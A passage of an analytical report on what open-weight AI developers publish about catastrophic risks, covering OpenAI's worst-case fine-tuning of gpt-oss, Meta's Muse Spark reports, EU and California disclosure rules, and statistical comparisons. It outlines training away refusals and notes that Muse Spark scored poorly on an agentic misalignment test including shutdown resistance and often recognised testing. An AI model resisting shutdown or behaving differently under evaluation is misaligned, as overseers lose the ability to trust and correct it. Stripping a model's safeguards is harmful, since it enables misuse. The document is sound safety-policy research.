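At least two of them, OpenAI and Meta, do. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained copies to be as dangerous as they could make them, and the company published the results. Meta disclosed almost nothing about severe risks when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. A year later it published a safety report of more than 150 pages on Muse Spark, a closed model, and in October 2026 it released the weights of a later version. Both companies are American and have safety frameworks. The evidence on other open developers is thinner, and most of it suggests that they publish little about what an attacker could do with their weights.

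The fairest comparison uses each developer's newest flagship open-weight language model as of late 2026. Otherwise the result would depend on which model someone picked from each company, and an old report might only reflect the norms of its time. Meta's entry in the table follows this rule. OpenAI's entry is gpt-oss, chosen because of the published worst-case study. The framework column relies mainly on the December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks.

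| Developer | Country | Framework | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Autonomy and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Muse Spark Open) | US | Yes | Met Meta's threshold for release | Met Meta's threshold for release | Met Meta's threshold for release |
| OpenAI (gpt-oss) | US | Yes | Tested a version trained for biology | Tested a version trained for hacking | Not part of the worst-case study |
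| Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA | US | Yes | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Cohere | Canada | Yes, without thresholds | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Naver | South Korea | Yes | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| IBM | US | No, only a summary of its governance | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | None by December 2025 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
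| AI21 Labs; LG; Aleph Alpha; Ai2, Arcee and Reflection AI | Israel; South Korea; Germany; US | Not on METR's list | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The table supports conclusions only about Meta and OpenAI, because "not checked" leaves open what a developer has published. Checking Amazon's Ergo would be especially informative because Amazon's framework provides for publishing information about its evaluations at launch, at least for models it counts as frontier models. For most of the other developers, the best evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025.

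### A survey of ten popular models

For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the technical reports and model cards of ten widely downloaded language models. They started from the organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face in October 2025, kept those that had released such a model that year, and took the most popular model from each.

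They looked for five kinds of safeguard that still matter once the weights are public. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist tampering, or test what a tampered version can do. It can also release the model in stages, or build in ways of tracing copies. None of the ten sets of documents mentioned training against tampering, staged release or tracing. The other two safeguards came up as follows:

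| Model | Developer | Country | Data curation for safety | Tests of tampered versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | US | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | US | A full section | No mention |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | US | A paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | US | A paragraph | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | US | One to three sentences | No mention |
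| EXAONE-Deep | LG | South Korea | No mention | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | China | One to three sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | China | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | Renmin University | China | No mention | No mention |

Five of the six non-Chinese developers described some data curation for safety, but only one of the four Chinese developers did. This is weak evidence of a real difference by country. Casper and colleagues recorded how much a developer wrote, not whether the method worked, and some of the passages concern later training rather than the original data. A paragraph on filtering may also be about pornography or abuse, which would be content safety rather than catastrophic risk.

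Nine of the ten developers have nothing in the last column, which comes closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA all had frameworks by December 2025, so a framework evidently doesn't guarantee that a developer publishes this kind of test. (Microsoft's report on Phi-4 dates from December 2024 and may be older than its framework.) LG's row is identical to DeepSeek's and Z.ai's, so LG is a second non-Chinese company, after Mistral, whose documents look much like the Chinese ones.

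The survey doesn't cover everything a developer might report. A company could have published an ordinary biology test of its released model and still get "no mention" in every column. Casper and colleagues also left out the separate moderation models that IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba offer, because anyone who runs a model can run it without them.

Some of the findings are already out of date, because Z.ai has released GLM-5.3 in stages and Moonshot has cut hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

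### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it before release in the way an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this.

They objected that earlier reports, including Google's on Gemma and Meta's on Llama 3, had used refusal rates to estimate possible harm, even though those rates describe only the released version of a model.

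The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, access to specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could train an existing one much further. The researchers then trained a nearly finished copy of the larger of the two gpt-oss models as this attacker would, using OpenAI's best training methods.

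They first removed the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Its general abilities held up. They then trained two specialised models, one on biology questions and better use of a web browser, and the other on 264 computer-security puzzles.

#### Biology

The biology specialist improved a great deal over the released gpt-oss, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the specialist beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The specialist stayed below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

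OpenAI needed two comparisons to decide on the release. The first was with its own closed model o3, which it had already judged below "High" capability. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The specialist beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and did worse on the other three.

The second comparison was with what attackers could already download, which at the time meant mostly Chinese models. Against DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, the specialist was generally the strongest, but usually not by much:

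- on practical knowledge that rarely gets written down, it was about level with Kimi K2;
- on mistakes in published protocols, it was slightly ahead of DeepSeek's model;
- on the long written questions, the differences from all three were within the margin of error;
- on troubleshooting protocols that are not available online, it was clearly ahead of all three.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. The specialist did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models without advancing them substantially.

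The study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers retrained gpt-oss but not the Chinese models. DeepSeek's model might have caught up with the same retraining. For a decision about whether to release a model, it is better to overstate what the model adds than to understate it.

#### Hacking

Training for hacking achieved much less. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The version trained for hacking did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. On simulated computer networks, all the models scored zero unless the researchers gave them hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early, and had little to do with security knowledge.

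An attacker can also try repeatedly, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for finding flaws in a copy of open-source code, but would attract attention on a live network. These results are now only of historical interest because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can exploit real software flaws.

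#### What the study left out

OpenAI's framework also covers AI that improves itself. The researchers didn't test for this because they thought that gpt-oss was far from the threshold and that a little extra training wouldn't bring it close. They also acknowledge that their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task.

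They also found no clear safety benefit from OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model without those cuts. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend filtering as one of the most durable defences for open models. Casper and colleagues note that other teams have got good results from it, so success may depend on how thoroughly a developer filters.

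OpenAI was assessing its own product and reached a conclusion that suited it. But it published enough detail, including the assumed attacker, the rival models and the threshold, for an outsider to dispute that conclusion. Mistral and the Chinese developers have published nothing comparable on biology.

A small developer couldn't afford the whole exercise, but it could probably afford the first half. According to Casper and colleagues, removing a model's safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and people have already shared thousands of open models altered this way. A developer could remove the safeguards from its own model and then run existing biology and hacking tests on it.

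Wallace and colleagues warn about the marginal-risk argument, on which their own conclusion partly rests. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release will look acceptable, but the risk can still add up to a dangerous level over many releases. Wallace and colleagues therefore think developers should also consider absolute risk.

### Meta before and after

When Meta released Llama 4, its framework did not commit the company to publishing assessments, and Meta gave no methods or results for its CBRN tests. Meta scored 29 points lower in Stanford's 2025 transparency index, which used Llama 4 as its flagship model, than it had the year before, a drop of about half.

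Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026 is very different. It covers the three dangers named in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would help people cause serious chemical or biological harm, and it rated the model "high risk" in that area before safeguards. It then trained the model to refuse requests for such help, added systems to detect persistent misuse, and released it as the model behind its assistant, Meta AI.

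Muse Spark scored 43.5% on CyberGym, almost the same as Z.ai's GLM-5, but Meta used the score as evidence about risk. Meta also reported 65.4% on a set of security puzzles and zero on a harder test of complete attack scenarios, and concluded that the model was far from able to automate the attacks described in the framework.

The report also includes results unfavourable to Meta. Muse Spark scored 47.7 on a test of agentic misalignment, which looks for behaviour such as resisting shutdown. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, the best possible result. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark showed signs of knowing it was being tested more often than any model Apollo had previously examined. Meta investigated and found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

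#### Muse Glimmer

All this concerned a closed model. Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that people can run on a good home computer. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) reported that it scored 35 on a general capability index, against 14 for the larger Llama 4 model.

Meta's framework did not strictly apply to Glimmer. The model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, explains that Glimmer doesn't count as frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence". Other companies with a strong closed model and a weaker open one could use the same exemption and publish nothing, without breaking their own rules.

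Meta tested Glimmer's knowledge of biology and chemistry but did not report hacking or loss-of-control tests. It inferred that both risks were moderate or lower because the stronger Muse Spark had received that rating. The card also doesn't mention retraining the model as an attacker might.

Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a repost of the card, gives the full results. Glimmer did about as well as Google's and Alibaba's open models of similar size, and worse than Moonshot's much stronger Kimi K3 on all six tests. Meta made the marginal-risk argument properly in one table and one paragraph, concluding that Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible.

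The table also says something about Kimi K3 that Moonshot's own announcements do not. Meta had used the same six tests on Muse Spark in April:

| Test | Muse Spark (closed) | Kimi K3 (open) | Muse Glimmer (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 54.4% | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Work with human pathogens | 55.7% | 59.6% | 52.3% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 49.7% | 48.0% | 37.0% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 88.4% | 89.1% | 86.5% |
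| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 85.6% | 84.2% | 75.2% |
| Mistakes in laboratory protocols | 87.3% | 81.9% | 80.2% |

Meta, an American competitor of Moonshot, published results in which Kimi K3 did better than Muse Spark on three tests and worse on three. Meta thought Muse Spark dangerous enough to need special protections, while anyone can download Kimi K3 and train away its refusals. The scores don't prove that K3 is equally dangerous, because Meta also based its rating of Muse Spark on other tests, including some on the practical obstacles that stop real attackers, and it may have run the two models under different conditions. But the scores are a good reason for Moonshot to do its own biology testing.

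#### Muse Spark Open

On 15 October 2026 Meta released a far more powerful open model with 816 billion parameters. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had evaluated the model under its framework, "covering the most severe risks", and that the model met the thresholds for release.

That conclusion needs explaining. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes the open model as a version of Muse Spark. The original was "high risk" before safeguards, and so was its successor, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026). Meta's protections for the original relied partly on monitoring users, but Meta cannot monitor people who run the open model on their own machines. The open model still refuses some requests, and Meta gave it extra safety training, but users can undo that. Meta also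 released it with support for further reinforcement learning, the method OpenAI used to remove the refusals from gpt-oss.

Meta might reasonably argue, as it did for Glimmer, that attackers already had Kimi K3, but it doesn't do so in the announcement. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report soon. Those documents should show whether Meta tested a version with the safeguards removed.

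Meta's reporting improved greatly between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. Meta had a framework throughout, so having one can't explain the improvement. In that time, it rewrote the framework, set up a new research division and built much more capable models, and disclosure laws changed. Any of these could have contributed.

### IBM and AI21

A developer can also be very transparent without a framework. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), the highest score in the index's three editions. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, scored 66, DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18.

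*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored five companies on open models, and they fell into two groups. IBM and AI21 averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Neither nationality nor frameworks explain this split. Meta, which is American and had a framework, scored about the same as DeepSeek, while IBM scored three times as much without a framework.

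Business model fits the scores better. The three highest scorers, IBM, AI21 and the closed developer Writer, all sell mainly to other companies. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model has good reason to ask where the training data came from, and 34 of the index's 100 questions are about data, computing power and other resources used to build a model.

Scores also reflected the effort companies put into reporting. IBM, AI21 and Meta filled in their own reports for Stanford, while its team had to compile the reports for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher. Even AI21, which raised its score from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, stopped publishing the computing power, energy use and emissions of its training, all of which it had disclosed in 2024.

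Despite its openness, IBM seems to report little about catastrophic risk. A company can earn some of Stanford's risk points by stating that it has no thresholds or outside evaluators, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't show that it tests for dangerous capabilities. METR noted that IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks. Casper and colleagues found that the documents for Granite 3.3 had a full section on data curation, the longest treatment of the subject among the ten models, but nothing on tampered versions.

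IBM's documents could still contain a biology or hacking test somewhere. Granite 3.3 is also a small model, so IBM had less to report than Moonshot or Meta. Still, IBM's record suggests that thorough disclosure about how a company builds a model is a poor guide to what it discloses about severe risks. The Chinese technical reports, which cover architecture and training in detail, suggest the same.

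### Which Seoul signatories kept their promise

Ten months after the Seoul signatories' deadline for publishing a framework, METR's list stood as follows:

| Status in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
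| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |

01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu are the only Chinese companies among the twenty signatories. None of the three had published a framework, while twelve of the other seventeen had. This is the best evidence so far that Chinese developers are different. If nationality made no difference, there would be about a 5% chance of all three being among the eight signatories without a full framework.

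The numbers are small, though, and the groups also differ in age and size. All three Chinese signatories are young companies that release open weights, whereas the twelve signatories that published frameworks include several of the world's largest technology firms. Mistral is the fairer comparison, and it also failed to publish a framework. Cohere, a smaller developer, did publish one, but it sets no thresholds.

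Developers from the same country often differed in whether they published a framework. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 published one, but the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre, did not. In the United States, the start-up Magic published one and Inflection, also a start-up, did not.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework by July 2026. Z.ai staff later helped write one, but it doesn't bind the company. The status of 01.AI, MiniMax, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute since December 2025 is less clear. DeepSeek's new risk policy doesn't change the count, because DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments.

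## Whether disclosure laws change what developers publish

Companies faced no fine for ignoring their Seoul promises, but EU law has imposed duties on the same subject since August 2025, and California law has done so since January 2026. Although Mistral is a French company, it publishes no more about catastrophic risk than its Chinese rivals. The main reason may be that the EU rules require developers to report to a regulator but seldom to the public. The strictest of those rules also may not have applied to Mistral Large 3.

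California's law requires publication. Meta is the clearest example of a developer that reported more after such a requirement took effect, though the law may not be the cause.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. As CSET (2025) explains, the lower tier starts at 10^23 training operations and covers transparency and copyright. The upper tier is for models "with systemic risk", and their developers must also:

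- test the model to identify systemic risks;
- assess and reduce those risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and intrusion.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but it defines the tier by capability, as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed safety rules assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the 10^25 threshold could soon cover hundreds of models and asked the European Commission for a quick way to contest the presumption. A developer some months behind the leaders, as Mistral is, could reasonably argue that its models don't belong in the upper tier.

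The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from its documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Publishing the weights therefore doesn't excuse the developer of a systemic-risk model from assessing its dangers. The Act also applies to foreign companies that offer models in the EU, so a sufficiently large DeepSeek model would carry the same duties as a Mistral one.

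These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall were due to start on 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has used them against any of the developers discussed here.

### The report that goes to Brussels

The Act doesn't explain in detail how to assess a systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides that detail. Regulators presume that a company following the Code is complying with the Act, and the European Commission (2025) promised signatories that enforcement would focus on whether they kept to the Code. Other companies have to demonstrate compliance in their own way.

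The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to systemic-risk models. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company preparing to release such a model has to:

1. write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, and approve it at least two weeks before release;
2. identify the model's risks, always including CBRN weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation;
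3. test for those risks, trying as hard as a relevant attacker would to bring out the model's dangerous abilities;
4. bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions;
5. decide whether the risks are acceptable, and reduce them if they aren't;
6. give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report on the model by the time it goes on the market.

In the model report, a company has to justify its decision to release the model and state what would invalidate that justification. The report includes all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards. The AI Office receives it unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions. The company normally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

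A small company may provide less detail, but a proper report on a Mistral flagship model would still include biology results and worst-case hacking tests, which Mistral's public documents lack.

### When the public gets a summary

The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The measure doesn't specify who decides when publication is necessary, so in practice the company decides first.

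A developer does not have to publish a summary if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an acceptable reference model. If Mistral had wanted to use this exemption for Large 3, it might have chosen DeepSeek's R1 as the reference, because R1 was on the market before the Code appeared and anyone can examine its weights. Mistral would have run quick benchmarks of general ability and of each dangerous skill on both models. It could have claimed the exemption if Large 3 scored no higher on any of them and it had no other reason to think Large 3 more dangerous.

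This is the marginal-risk argument in legal form, with the measurements that open developers usually leave out. But the company submits those measurements to the AI Office in its model report, so readers of its website would see neither the comparison nor the summary.

Large 4 would be harder to exempt. In October 2026, Mistral advertised it as one of the world's top five models on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index and reported that it solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. Mistral could hardly claim it was no better at hacking than a model from early 2025. The company could use a newer reference model only if the AI Office had already received a report on that model.

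CSET criticised the conditions on publication because they greatly reduce public scrutiny of companies' safety practices.

### Whether the rules cover Mistral's models

Mistral was among the first 26 companies to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, while Meta refused on the grounds that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The signatory list on the European Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also includes Amazon, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax.

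A company can sign the Code without having a systemic-risk model, because the Code's other two chapters apply to general-purpose models more widely. On its legal pages, Mistral classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", without mentioning systemic risk, and it uses the same label for three versions of Medium 3. This suggests that Mistral puts these models in the lower tier, but it isn't conclusive, because systemic-risk models are general-purpose models too.

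Large 3 could easily have stayed below the threshold of 10^25 operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. According to Mistral (2025), Large 3 has 41 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold after about 41 trillion tokens. That is more than the 36 trillion Alibaba used for Qwen3, which was itself an unusually large amount.

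Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so its training would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion tokens. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each ran at 40% of a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, the chips would perform 10^25 operations in roughly 30 days. Large 4 is therefore probably over the threshold, unless its training was short or inefficient.

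In that case, Mistral should have sent the AI Office a report when the public preview opened on 6 October. The office could have allowed 15 more working days, until 27 October, in exchange for an interim report. Mistral released an improved version with the weights on 29 October, and if the changes undermined the original risk assessment, an updated report was due before that release. Mistral could have filed all of these reports without publishing anything. The Future of Life Institute found no published Mistral framework in July, and no public summary for Large 4 seems to have appeared by early December.

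The rules on older models may also give Mistral more time to comply. A footnote in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, quotes the Commission's guidance that developing a model further after its main training run doesn't create a new model. Mistral lists Medium 3.5, from April 2026, as a version of Medium 3.0, from May 2025. If both came from the same main training run, Medium 3.5 may share Medium 3.0's deadline of August 2027.

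### California and other American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A company covered by the law must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role in them. The law covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident, such as help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. A violation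 can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

The EU Code makes publication depend on whether it is "necessary", but California's SB 53 does not. METR revised its template after California passed the law. The August 2025 version included a promise to publish summaries "as necessary", while the overview of the November version included the promise without that condition.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53 but sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. It was due to take effect in January 2027, so it hasn't yet compelled anyone to publish. Illinois legislators considered regulating frontier developers in SB 315.

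OpenAI almost certainly counts as a large frontier developer under California law. Meta, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba easily pass the revenue test, but whether they are covered also depends on how much computing they used for training, which companies rarely publish. Mistral probably isn't covered, since its 3,800 chips would have needed about ten months to reach 10^26 operations.

Even a covered company doesn't have to publish a risk summary for a small open model. Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, would have needed more than 500 trillion training tokens to reach the training-compute threshold.

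### Telling a regulator and telling the public

| Rules | Severe risks covered | What officials receive | What the public must receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for systemic-risk models | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | The full model report | Summaries, if "necessary" |
| China's assessment before a public launch | None of these | Documents and tests on 31 risks, mostly about content, fairness and reliability | Nothing |
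| California's SB 53, for large frontier developers | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Incident reports and summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | The framework, and a risk summary for each new frontier model |

Outsiders may therefore see neither a European model report nor a Chinese security filing, even when both exist. Someone comparing technical reports would find the same gap in each country. But if Large 4 is a systemic-risk model and Mistral followed the Code, the AI Office has results on biological weapons, whereas China's compulsory assessment doesn't require any.

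Mistral is a better baseline for what developers publish than for what they test. Like Chinese developers, it may have less reason to write for the public because it answers to officials, so that part of the regulatory explanation isn't specific to China. The two governments do, however, ask about different dangers.

Zhang and colleagues propose making dangerous-capability evaluations a condition of registration in China. This could greatly improve what Chinese officials know without changing what companies publish in their technical reports.

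Governments can also learn about a model without a formal filing. Before releasing the weights of Large 4, Mistral let "state authorities", security companies and vetted partners test a version with less moderation and expanded hacking capabilities. This sounds close to a dangerous-capability evaluation, but Mistral reported a refusal rate for the public version when it announced the weights.

Developers have good reason to keep some results confidential, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker. But when the weights are open, a confidential report to a regulator is a poor substitute for public reporting. A hospital or bank that runs Large 4 on its own machines has to manage the model's risks itself, without access to the report filed in Brussels.

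### Whether a duty to publish changes behaviour

Meta's record fits the view that laws matter when they compel publication. Its thin disclosure on Llama 4 came before SB 53 became law, and its long report on Muse Spark came out three months after the law took effect. Meta had refused to sign the EU Code, so a promise to follow the Code can't explain the change.

Other companies acted at about the same time. The Future of Life Institute observed in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. All five are American or American-owned. Mistral and the three Chinese developers in the index, which still had no framework, were probably less exposed to California's law.

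The pattern is only suggestive, because the two groups differ in much more than their legal duties. The five companies had frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and most of them keep their best models closed. Meta had also changed in other ways since Llama 4. It did more than a company that cared only about avoiding fines would have done. It published far more than a summary, including unflattering results, and assessed Muse Glimmer even though the model was well below the legal threshold.

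A legal duty isn't necessary for disclosure either. OpenAI published its worst-case tests of gpt-oss five months before SB 53 took effect, and Moonshot disclosed its hacking scores without any known requirement to do so. The law probably matters most for companies that otherwise wouldn't publish. Meta is the best example, though nobody knows what it would have published without SB 53.

Requiring developers to publish also doesn't guarantee a good document. The Future of Life Institute found that the new frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions.

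### Whether the leading companies shaped the rules

Lawmakers may also have based the law on what the most open companies were already doing. Anthropic's framework, for instance, was two years older than SB 53. Under the statute, covered companies must explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", in a passage that METR quotes. If the law largely copied existing practice, the fuller disclosure by covered companies is weak evidence that the law changed what they publish.

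This account fits SB 53 better than the EU Code. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, with comments from companies. CSET judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice in 2025. For example, it requires companies to set measurable risk tiers in advance, but almost none had defined what level of risk they would accept.

The Code's strictest requirements cover what companies must do and what they must tell the AI Office. Its public disclosure requirements are weaker than what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing voluntarily. Companies that already published regularly could therefore continue as before, and Mistral, which had not, could sign the Code without starting to.

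## What the comparison can show about causes

In the July 2026 index, lacking a safety framework perfectly predicted that a company would publish no tests for dangerous capabilities, and being Chinese predicted it well. Neither pattern proves a cause. Both come from nine companies, and the only evidence for frameworks over nationality as the explanation comes from one of them, Mistral.

### How likely the patterns are by chance

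The Future of Life Institute found dangerous-capability evaluations for the flagship models of five of six non-Chinese companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). It found none for the sixth, Mistral, or for the three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai), apart from a hacking score for Z.ai that was not connected to risk.

If nationality made no difference and the four silent companies were chosen at random from the nine, all three Chinese companies would be among them about 5% of the time. There are 126 ways to choose four companies from nine, and 6 of them include all three Chinese companies, because the fourth can be any of the other six.

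The four silent companies are also the four without a framework. There are 126 ways to choose four of the companies, so a random choice would have about a 0.8% chance of matching those four.

Silence is as closely associated with open weights as with nationality. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had released the weights of their flagships in the index, and all three were silent. Alibaba was the only silent company with a closed flagship. If the four silent companies were picked at random, all three open-weight developers would be among them in 6 of 126 possible draws, the same proportion as for the three Chinese companies.

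Without Mistral, the index would have had eight companies, and the three silent ones would all have been Chinese and lacked a framework. Either trait would then have perfectly separated the silent companies from the other five, a match with a 1 in 56 probability of occurring by chance. Nobody could have told from the index which trait mattered.

The result also depends on which tests one looks for:

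| Kind of test | Companies that reported none | Chance that these include all three Chinese companies | Chance that these include all four companies without a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any dangerous-capability evaluation | 4 of 9 | 5% | 0.8% |
| Automated AI research | 5 of 9 | 12% | 4% |
| Manipulation of people | 6 of 9 | 24% | 12% |
| Trials of how much the model helps human volunteers to do harm | 9 of 9 | 100% | 100% |

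OpenAI and Meta reported no manipulation tests, and no company reported a trial with volunteers for its flagship model. When every company leaves out a test, we don't need a reason specific to China to explain why Chinese companies leave it out.

The 5% chance for the Seoul signatories comes from a similar calculation. There are 1,140 ways to choose three companies from twenty, and in 56 of them all three are among the eight that, by METR's count, had not published a framework. The chance falls below 2% if the narrower documents from IBM and Samsung count as frameworks.

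Zhang and colleagues are right that the failure to publish is not specific to Chinese companies, since five non-Chinese signatories also failed. But all of the Chinese signatories failed, compared with 29% of the rest. The Future of Life Institute similarly calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one", because one American, one Chinese and one European company received failing grades overall. Those grades show that companies can do badly anywhere, but companies could still do badly more often in one country than in another.

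### Why the percentages only illustrate

A figure of 5% is the chance of seeing the pattern if nationality is irrelevant. The chance that nationality is irrelevant is a different number, because it also depends on how plausible a Chinese cause was to begin with.

The calculation assumes a random sample, but the institute sought leading developers and at least one from each of three continents, and the Seoul signatories volunteered. Including just one more silent developer from outside China would have raised the result from 5% to 8%.

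Seven of the nine companies in the index also signed the Seoul commitments, so the two 5% figures are based largely on the same companies. Multiplying them would therefore overstate the evidence against chance.

The perfect match between frameworks and reporting is less impressive than it looks from the 0.8% figure. Some frameworks promise published results, so having a framework and reporting tests are partly the same behaviour. The match is also recent, since a year earlier Meta had a framework but gave no methods or results for its tests of Llama 4.

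"Has a framework" is also a crude category. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks and found their commitments so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do. The median score was about 18%, and a company that copied the best practice from every rival would have scored only 54%.

The patterns nearly disappear when the comparison covers only open models. Of the ten popular open models that Casper and colleagues examined, only OpenAI's came with published tests of a tampered version. OpenAI is an American company with a framework, but a developer picked at random from the ten had a 60% chance of being non-Chinese and a 40% chance of having a framework. This one case is therefore very weak evidence that either trait leads developers to publish such tests.

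Casper and colleagues also checked the documents for six image and video generators, most of which other researchers had linked to deepfakes. The documents for one of the two Chinese models and one of the four others included a few sentences on filtering training data for safety. None mentioned tampering tests, staged release or any of the other safeguards. Deepfakes are not a catastrophic risk in the sense used here, but these documents don't show Chinese developers reporting less than others either.

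Mistral's silence supports the view that frameworks are what matters, but how strongly depends on how likely a company like Mistral would be to stay silent if silence were distinctively Chinese. Suppose, with invented figures, that this probability is 30%, compared with 90% if frameworks are what matters. Mistral's silence then triples the odds in favour of the framework view, so someone who began at 50% should move to 75%. Someone who thinks careless omissions are common everywhere might replace the 30% with 60%, and should then move only from 50% to 60%.

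### Why comparing only companies without a framework can mislead

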